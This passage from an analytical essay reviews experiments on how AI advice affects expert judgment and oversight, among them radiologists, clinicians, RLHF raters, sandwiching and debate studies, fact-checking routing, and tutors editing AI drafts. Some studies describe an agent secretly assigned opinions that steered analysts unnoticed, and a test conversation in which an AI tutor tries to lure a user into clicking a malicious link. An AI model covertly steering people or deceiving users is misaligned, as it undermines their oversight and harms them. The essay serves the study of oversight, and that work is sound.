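Radiologists can be confident without being skilled, so harm to confident radiologists doesn't establish harm to skilled ones. Feiyang Yu and colleagues tested the link with skill more directly in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), using data from 140 radiologists whose unaided performance they knew. Years of experience didn't reliably predict who benefited from the AI, and less accurate radiologists didn't consistently benefit more than accurate ones. Whether the AI was right mattered more, since its errors made radiologists less accurate.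 This study had nearly three times as many readers as the mammography study, which makes it better evidence about skill. It shows that skilled radiologists were neither consistently disadvantaged nor reliably protected.

### Years of experience

Studies often find that experienced people resist wrong advice better than inexperienced people do. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Dratsch told Inside Precision Medicine that the researchers expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced radiologists most. All groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

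The very experienced radiologists clearly did best, but the study had no readings without suggestions, so we can't tell whose accuracy fell most. Suppose that very experienced radiologists would have rated 80% of those mammograms correctly alone, and inexperienced ones 50%. Then the wrong suggestions would have lowered the first group's accuracy by 34 points and the second group's by 30, so the very experienced radiologists would have lost slightly more accuracy even though their experience helped them catch errors.

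*Stuck on Suggestions*, the experiment with pathologists, has the baseline that Dratsch's study lacks. Twenty-eight people who worked in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task while able to see an AI's estimate. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one common genetic test requires.

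In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, someone who had been right without the AI sided with its wrong estimate. This is the experiment's widely quoted automation bias rate of 7%. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right or the person had already been wrong, so when the AI was wrong, people who had been right must have sided with it more than 7% of the time.

In another 29 assessments, the AI led someone to correct a wrong judgment. By the 25% line, the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good, although people's mean error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

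For half of the images, a ten-second countdown put participants under time pressure. There were 19 reversals both with and without the countdown. But when people followed the AI into an error, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. They also relied on the AI more in general under time pressure, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

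More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which counts against the idea that competence makes people more deferential. The researchers sorted people into four bands of experience, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. Someone with over 15 years in the field would score about 0.18 lower than someone with under five, but only two participants had under five years. The scale also doesn't distinguish between moving towards right and wrong advice, so lower reliance could mean better judgment or more stubbornness.

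By contrast, Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters found that those who worked with the better AI assessed job applications less accurately than those who worked with the worse one. They also spent less time on each application and were more willing to accept the AI's choice. Recruiters with the worse AI put in more effort and learned to work with it. These differences came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

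This experiment is the strongest support for the version of the claim in which skilled people stop checking. A better AI can justify less checking even if accuracy falls somewhat, but the recruiters may have overrated it, as the workers do in Qi and Wang's model. The experiment shows that experienced recruiters responded more to the AI's quality, but this does not show that they checked less than inexperienced ones.

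Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched experts and novices use a modern AI agent and found that the experts checked more. Twenty designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists had 30 minutes for a task that a large US company had used to hire data scientists. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, and were told in the brief that the dataset didn't record who had left.

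Without intervention, the agent invented a substitute for the missing information and then predicted that substitute from the same variables it had used to create it. The resulting model appeared to be over 90% accurate, but that figure did not measure how well it predicted whether anyone would leave. Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned the agent's assumptions and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often left the important decisions to the agent.

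Because they took this care, the experts finished less. People who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid analysis, so a manager who counted finished notebooks would have rewarded the less reliable analysts. The experiment was small, and Ma and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. Participants also had to think aloud while a researcher sat with them, which may have made the experts more careful than usual.

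### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Several medical experiments show that professionals do worse when given wrong advice, but they don't show whether the effect is larger for the most skilled. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased model relied on didn't significantly reduce this drop.

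In a randomised trial reported in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affected 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice on all six, while the other received advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

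This is evidence that training doesn't make physicians immune to overreliance. But the comparison group had good advice, so part of the gap comes from help the second group didn't get. If a physician in the second group would have got a hard case wrong alone, that error lowers the group's score even though the AI didn't cause it. Jabbour's experiment avoids this problem by comparing clinicians with the AI to clinicians without it.

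Dane Morey and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in nursing. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to judge which of ten hospital patients were heading for an emergency. AI predictions improved their judgments when the AI was most accurate, but worsened them by more when it was most misleading. Most participants were still in training, and 12 nurses are too few to tell whether qualified staff resisted the AI better.

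Older research suggests smaller effects. Reviews that *Stuck on Suggestions* cites found that wrong advice overturned right judgments in 6% to 11% of cases across several medical specialities. One estimate is that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. For a doctor who is wrong in 20% of cases when working alone, this would raise the error rate to about 25%. The newer experiments used advice that the researchers had deliberately made misleading, and the language model could also generate arguments for its mistakes, so it isn't surprising that they found more harm.

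### An agent with random opinions

Professionals also make many decisions that have no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about such decisions, that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the choices that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

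Fifty analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative wanted to extend the service to all its farms if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to end it. The analysts specialised in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. All had passed a test in it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026).

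*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices about method that each analyst had to make. They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare how farms had changed over time, or compare their current productivity using statistical adjustments. They could estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership, and they could count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case, but the choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to reverse the recommendation.

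For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. It had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, to falsify nothing, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers randomised the agent's leaning on the final recommendation in the same way. They had registered four tests.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's leaning | p-value |
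| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst's choice on the four questions of method | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Analyst's final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending something at odds with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a view already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the coin had landed on the other side, roughly 72% of the choices would have been different. Agreement ranged from 81% to 92% across the four choices, according to RedUSERS's *Anthropic advierte sobre la influencia de los agentes* (2026).

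The agent's leaning on the final recommendation had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance. But by then the agent had already influenced the estimate on which the recommendation depended. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted the recommendations from the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone. They correctly predicted 82% of the decisions to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An organisation that asked its experts to check only the final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

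When analysts had already taken a view and the agent disagreed, they changed their minds 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. But on 77% of the choices, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Afterwards, the 50 analysts explained their choices without access to the agent. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and RedUSERS reports that the agent had influenced this group as much as the others. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its opinions.

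People can also be unaware of such influences when no AI is involved. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' valuations did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgment. The analysts' silence about Claude is less damning than this denial, because someone who accepts a good argument will naturally repeat it later and may see no reason to say where it came from. But their silence does mean that an organisation can't tell from an expert's explanation how much an AI shaped the decision.

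### Why deference is not always error

None of this is overreliance, because neither option was wrong. By the checking rule, deliberating over two equally good options would waste effort, so a busy analyst could reasonably leave the choice to the agent.

The problem appears when many people consult the same model. If ten analysts working separately split five to five, a reader learns that the result depends on the method. If all ten use an agent with the same leaning and follow it 86% of the time, eight or nine of them will agree, and the reader may mistake one opinion for a consensus. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warn of this, including in supposedly independent reviews of AI safety. Claude seems to have consistent leanings. According to KIberblick, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs without being told to take sides.

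The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent influences experts, because the researchers told their agent to argue for one side. An agent with a preference but no such instruction might mention both options or ask the expert. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which is a reason for caution about the smaller effects. It matters little for the main result, because no reasonable choice of analysis could create a 72-point effect. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the statistics but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in data analysis for no more than two years.

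The trial is also weaker evidence about competence than its headlines suggest. IT之家 reports that experience, education and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, and nearly all of them followed the agent most of the time, so the researchers could have detected only large differences between them. The trial also included no novices for comparison.

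Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% for analysts who used it, and their median time was 90 minutes rather than 65. Because these 11 chose to work unaided, the gap isn't a fair measure of the agent's benefit, but it suggests that some qualified people could not have done this task well unaided in the time they spent on it. Recruiting professionals is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can do the task alone.

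### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI did alone and together. People with an AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something.

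When people outperformed the AI, working with it improved their results by about 0.46 standard deviations. Adding a person to an AI that was already better at the task made the results about 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This seems to contradict the mammography result. The six best readers recalled more of both the easier and the difficult cancers than CAD marked, though the differences weren't statistically significant. They should therefore have done better with CAD, but they did worse.

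This is partly because the two analyses look at different cases. The meta-analysis averages over every item in an experiment, including those the AI got right. Povyakalo and colleagues found the loss in only 15 of 180 mammograms. They had selected these 15 for difficulty, and CAD had failed to mark most of them. A reader could do worse with CAD on those 15 and still do as well or better with it overall.

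The two analyses also differ in that Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments, while Povyakalo and colleagues compared stronger and weaker readers who used the same system. In some of the experiments, people may have outperformed the AI only because it was poor and made mistakes that were easy to spot. Both results could be true if people generally benefit from an AI that is worse than they are, but the strongest of them get some hard cases wrong that only they would have got right without it.

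The meta-analysis is still evidence against the idea that competent people usually do worse with an AI's help. Real people who are better than an AI at a task seem to correct enough of its errors to benefit from it, unlike the hypothetical supervisor who was less accurate with the AI than alone.

It is less clear how long this will last. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many tasks. As this continues, more supervisors will join the group that made the results worse. They may be as skilled as before, but the AI they check will need less correction, and its remaining errors will be harder to see.

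More recent studies of language models disagree about who gains most. Ma and colleagues' review includes studies in which less experienced workers benefited more, studies in which experts did, and studies in which AI held experts back. In one of these, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when they were about 20% slower. Time limits may explain some of the disagreement, as one study found that AI narrowed differences in skill when people were short of time and widened them when they weren't. Most of this research measures speed or the quality of finished work, not whether people caught the AI's mistakes.

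### Which version of the claim survives

Skilled people gain less from AI in some settings but not in others. They gain less when the AI mainly corrects mistakes they don't make, as CAD did for the easier cancers. But the radiologists in Yu's study didn't follow this pattern, and an expert who can tell good advice from bad may gain more from an AI than a novice who can't.

AI assistance does active harm in individual cases where its advice is wrong, because professionals often give up answers they would have got right alone, as Jabbour's clinicians and the pathologists did. Whether this leaves them worse off overall depends on how often the AI is wrong on cases they could have handled, and on how much its right advice helps elsewhere. The evidence that the most skilled people are harmed more than others is much weaker. It comes mainly from six mammogram readers, and the larger study of radiologists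 did not find the same thing.

The idea that competent people check less has the weakest support. In Dell'Acqua's study, experienced recruiters became less careful when they had a good AI, and this may become more common as AI improves. But experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions more often, and the experts in Ma's study reviewed the agent's work more critically than the novices did.

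Competence usually helps supervisors catch errors, but competent supervisors don't necessarily give up fewer right answers than novices do. A better test would measure each person's skill in one session, record their unaided answers to the test items in a second, and show them the same items with randomly placed AI errors in a third. Separate sessions would keep researchers from mistaking a lucky first score for skill that the AI then undermined. If researchers also recorded how long people spent on each item, they could see whether the skilled ones had stopped checking the AI's answers or had checked them and been persuaded.

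## Experiments with people who rate AI answers for training and evaluation

Companies that develop language models pay people to judge AI answers, then use those judgments to train the models. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters regularly prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it highly and the language model learns to produce it.

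An occasional mistake by one rater does little damage, because other raters will usually judge similar answers correctly. Errors that raters share are harder to remove. Suppose five raters compare the same two answers. If each has a 70% chance of picking the right one, the majority will pick it about 84% of the time. If the wrong answer is so persuasive that each has only a 30% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and adding raters will lower that figure further.

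### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

As AI improves, raters more often face answers they can't judge alone. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways for people to judge such answers, usually with help from AI. In one method, debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which to believe. In another, a model critiques an answer to help the rater find its flaws.

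These methods are hard to test because nobody can tell whether a method worked if nobody can judge the answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both good and bad medical writing, and doctors would grade the advice. A method that keeps working in such tests might also work where no expert can check the answers.

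Sandwiching deliberately uses supervisors who can't do the task. That suits its purpose, but it means the results provide little evidence about competent supervisors like the Eedi tutors.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early, simplified version of the experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school, university and professional subjects. Five others answered 100 questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. The second group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat with a language model from Anthropic, and afterwards they answered a separate set of questions without it.

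In each group, one person did so well alone (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories) that the researchers left them out of the results. These two already had the skills the model was supposed to supply, so their data would have been the most informative about competent supervisors.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
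| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone, a result called complementarity. They were also overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, the four people's combined answer reached the highest possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could tell which tactics were working. Raters who judge answers that nobody can check won't have that feedback.

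Participants credited their results to tactics such as asking for single facts before asking for the answer, or starting a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a simpler explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Longer conversations were associated with wrong answers, though people may have talked for longer about harder questions.

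Rough arithmetic supports the simpler explanation. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score about 57% alone, which is what these participants scored. If they instead took the rest from a model that is right 57% of the time, they would score about 76%, and the participants scored 75%. Knowledge protects a rater who works this way from the model's errors only on the questions they can already answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage will shrink as models come to know more of what their raters know.

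### Raters who expect the AI to be right

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with questions that few participants could answer from memory. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat, as in a one-round debate. The researchers told everyone that the model was right most of the time but not always. They chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

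Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but people would have scored 75% by simply accepting the model's direct answers. Reading both arguments didn't significantly change overall accuracy. It made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and they did better on the questions the model got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly. This figure overstates how well people resisted wrong advice, because in 20 of those cases the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, the participant got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. Looking for contradictions may catch fewer errors as models improve, because it works only on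 models that contradict themselves.

The second study, by Recchia and colleagues, gave people far more time. Its participants were 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was, read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final estimates. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer.

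The list didn't make people more accurate: those who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In one example, two translations into Lojban differed by a single word, but some of GPT-4's suggestions were about words that both versions shared. Someone who looked those words up might have confirmed what GPT-4 said about them and still learned nothing about which translation was right.

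Recchia and colleagues suspect that this kind of false reassurance was common. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, participants on average became more confident in it after doing their research, even in a later wave of the study that paid $15 for each right answer. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. People who expected GPT-4 to be right may have taken every detail they could confirm as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but GPT-4 may also have gone wrong on questions where an online search would mislead anyone. Participants weren't following GPT-4 blindly, since they moved less towards its wrong answers than towards its right ones between their first and final estimates.

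Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers, and they also got 73% right on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 50% and 58%, and two others scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. If people that good had been equally common in the main study, about 21 of the 106 should have been able to reach such scores, but none did. Seeing the answers may have pulled nearly everyone towards GPT-4's own 75%, which would help weaker participants and hold back stronger ones. But the researchers didn't assign the ten people at random, and two high scorers are very little evidence.

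### Which answers to send to people, and what to show them

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the task of judging whether single sentences written by a chatbot are accurate. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, and specially trained raters established which ones were accurate. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains what the evidence shows about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

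The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when several voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the raters' votes were right 71.3% of the time. Sending these 280 sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

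Next, they tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help from the AI, and the others saw combinations of its search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right on the 280 sentences. The 43% is an estimate from the study's regression results.

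| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 43% | 69.8% |

Showing the evidence without the reasoning or verdict was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people who saw them did much worse than people with no help. Showing the verdict with a confidence score and no reasoning also led to overreliance. The verdict alone seemed to do some harm too, but this could have been due to chance. All the groups that got help had read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

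Raters can copy a verdict, and the AI's reasoning gives them an argument for it, but raters who see only quotations still have to decide what the evidence shows. Quotations can also help when the verdict is wrong, since the AI may have found the right passage and misread it. Raters who saw evidence spent longer on each sentence than those working alone, perhaps because they followed the links.

On these figures, if the AI were right more than about three-quarters of the time, people would be more accurate when shown its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence than when shown the evidence alone. But routing sends people the sentences on which the AI is least reliable, where showing its verdict is most likely to make them less accurate.

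One group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. They showed no sign of overreliance, but at 64.9% they did no better than people working alone. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

Bonuses for accuracy didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. With this bonus, people working alone did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% correct, up from 61.4%), but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did far worse than those working alone. Payment seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but it was combined with immediate feedback.

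### When the raters got better

In a later round, raters from the same pool who worked alone got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, up from 67.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy. Those who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence score, got 70.0% right, significantly fewer than those who worked alone.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether more able supervisors lose more from an AI's help. People who saw the same full output in the earlier round scored roughly 69%, so accuracy with that output hardly changed between rounds, while unaided accuracy rose by about seven points. The AI's output therefore seems to have cancelled most of the improvement. These raters were also better than the AI on these sentences, and in Vaccaro's meta-analysis, people who were better than the AI usually gained from working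 with it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to practise, and some raters in the later round had used the AI before, so the change could be due to familiarity with it rather than skill.

Practice may also account for about half of the gain in the study's best result. When raters had the evidence and several of them voted on each sentence, routing reached 91.3% overall accuracy, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters in the first round. But some of the raters with evidence had taken part in earlier rounds, and routing reached 90.3% with practised raters who had no help from the AI.

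### A wider range of tasks

Routing worked for fact-checking because the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a harder test, with almost 1,600 questions about expert knowledge, logic puzzles, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Routing between online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying them. On the deception questions, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

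The researchers then examined 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. People alone got 28.4% right and the model got 37.7%. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, got 38.3%. On the 46 questions that the model got right, seeing its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 that it got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

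When the model's main answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, which the paper treats as overreliance. But their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, so the suggestions must mostly have replaced other wrong answers. People working alone would get only a fifth of the questions right, so there were few right answers for the suggestions to replace.

On 15 of the 191 questions in the larger low-confidence set, however, most people were right when they worked alone, but most were wrong when they saw two wrong suggestions. Some of these questions were about humour, which people may handle better than the model does. Others were tedious puzzles that a careful person could solve, but the suggestions let people skip the work. Only a few people answered each question, so some of these reversals were probably due to chance.

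The researchers also tried splitting each question into smaller ones. The model answered the parts it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and combined everything into a final answer. Accuracy on the 122 questions was 26.3%, slightly lower than for people working alone. When the researchers combined participants' answers by vote, the method helped with questions that required looking up several facts (55% right, compared with 45%). On 12 expert science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. The method got all 17 deception questions wrong, while people working alone got nine right.

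The deception questions failed because the model divided up the wrong task. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while they discussed gardening. The model wrote ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so participants who noticed the deception had nowhere to report it. Splitting up a task can therefore create errors of omission that even an expert supervisor would struggle to correct.

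Participants who worked "alone" in this study could search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI entirely. Some answers counted as unaided may therefore have come partly from an AI.

### Raters who know the answer

None of these experiments compares how raters who know the answer and raters who don't respond to the same wrong AI output, and there is little direct evidence on this. Participants' professional backgrounds provide only weak evidence. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 16 participants had medical experience and ten had legal experience, and neither kind of experience predicted how much probability participants gave to the right answers. But that analysis pooled all the questions, including those on law and Lojban, so it could have missed an advantage that doctors had on the surgery questions.

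Experiments on debate are somewhat more relevant, because the judge's knowledge varies between them. According to Jain and colleagues, debate helps when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, such as a story only they can read, and helps little when the judge has it too. This suggests that informed raters gain less from debate, but it doesn't show whether they catch more of an AI's errors.

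Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with a single adviser who had to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made them less accurate. A judge who already knew the answer might be harder to persuade.

People who can do a task may still miss subtle errors in someone else's attempt. Recchia and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who found that language models often failed to show that a subtly incorrect program was wrong, even when they could solve the same problem from scratch. That study tested models, not people, but if human programmers have the same weakness, testing how well they write code on their own would overestimate how many of an AI's mistakes they can catch.

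## Tutors and teachers who check an AI's work

A maths tutor can solve the problems that a 14-year-old gets stuck on, whereas most of the raters above could not answer their questions alone. Tutoring is therefore a useful test of supervisors who know the subject. A reply to a pupil also has to teach as well as be correct. Suppose a pupil adds two fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms, and an AI drafts a reply that explains how to find a common denominator. A tutor who checks only the maths will approve this draft because the maths is right, but the pupil may copy the new method without learning what was wrong with the old one.

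### Experts who forget what is hard

People who know a subject well often misjudge what learners find difficult, which education researchers call the expert blind spot. Much of the evidence comes from algebra. Kenneth Koedinger and Mitchell Nathan gave high-school pupils the same problems both as equations and as short stories, such as one about a waiter's wages and tips. The pupils solved the story versions more often, partly because they could work backwards or try out numbers without using algebra.

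In 2000, Nathan and Koedinger asked 105 maths teachers to rank equations and story problems by difficulty. High-school teachers were the most likely to expect equations to be easier than story problems, and they predicted pupils' performance least accurately. Middle-school teachers predicted it most accurately. In 2003, Nathan and Anthony Petrosino questioned 48 trainee teachers and found that those who had studied more advanced maths were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems.

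Neither comparison isolates the effect of knowing maths. High-school and middle-school teachers see different pupils, and trainees have little classroom experience. Participants also predicted difficulty rather than checking a reply. But a tutor who finds a step obvious could easily approve a draft that leaves it out. Researchers could test this by planting wrong arithmetic in some drafts and removing a step from others, then comparing how often tutors catch each error.

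### What the Eedi tutors changed

The 17 tutors in the LearnLM trial had more experience to draw on than trainees do. All were qualified teachers, and ten had taught for more than ten years. They were told to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. They changed 926 of the 3,617 drafts, and *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* sorts the changes by their apparent main purpose.

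| Purpose | Share of changed drafts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace | 44.3% | LearnLM asked a pupil with the right answer to explain it. The tutor explained the last step instead. |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant. The tutor asked how many students were in the class. |
| Tone or persona | 19.5% | The tutor replaced "Okay" with "Great". |

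Most of these changes were about teaching, so the tutors must have read at least some of LearnLM's messages and checked more than the sums. But pace is one of the easier things to get right, because a bored pupil complains. All five tutors the researchers interviewed mentioned pupils' frustration with LearnLM's questions. A pupil who receives a confusing explanation, though, may just say "ok", and then nothing in the chat prompts the tutor to look again.

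The median change altered 59 characters. About 8% of the changes altered only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The paper's figure of 76.4% of drafts approved with little or no editing includes these as well as the untouched drafts. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. One single-character edit corrected the highest common factor of 6 and 9 from 2 to 3.

That was the only one of the five recorded errors that the reviewers classed as mathematical. Another draft contained the Chinese word for "triangle". In the remaining three, LearnLM got a detail of the exercise or conversation wrong. For example, it told a pupil who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". To catch this, a tutor has to look back at what the pupil chose, because the draft reads perfectly well on its own and knowing about probability doesn't help.

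### The drafts that nobody checked again

All five recorded errors came from drafts that tutors had changed. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label the purpose of each edit in those drafts. Two expert tutors then compared each original with its edited version to confirm the label, and tutors flagged any errors during this process. The researchers also searched the labelled edits for errors. The paper describes its audit as covering every draft, but neither its methods nor its appendices describe an independent review of the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged.

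That leaves only rough limits on the tutors' catch rate. If the approved drafts contained no errors, the tutors caught all five errors. If the tutors couldn't spot errors and changed drafts for unrelated reasons, the approved drafts would have had errors about as often as the changed ones, which would mean 14 or 15 more errors and a catch rate of about 26%. The true rate is probably between these limits, but the limits are themselves uncertain because there are only five known errors. One person spending 30 seconds on each approved draft could check them all in about 22 hours.

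No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* puts the model's error rate at 0.14% by counting only the five errors. It calculates that a pupil who exchanged 50 messages with such a tutor in every maths lesson would meet about 12 errors a year, which it presents as enough to worry about. Twelve is the low end of the range, and the pupil would meet about 47 if the approved drafts had errors as often as the changed ones.

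No More Marking also points out that the trial reported no error rate for the human tutors. The same tutors wrote their own messages in other sessions, and counting the errors in those messages would have measured their unaided accuracy, something most workplace studies don't do.

### Pupils' results

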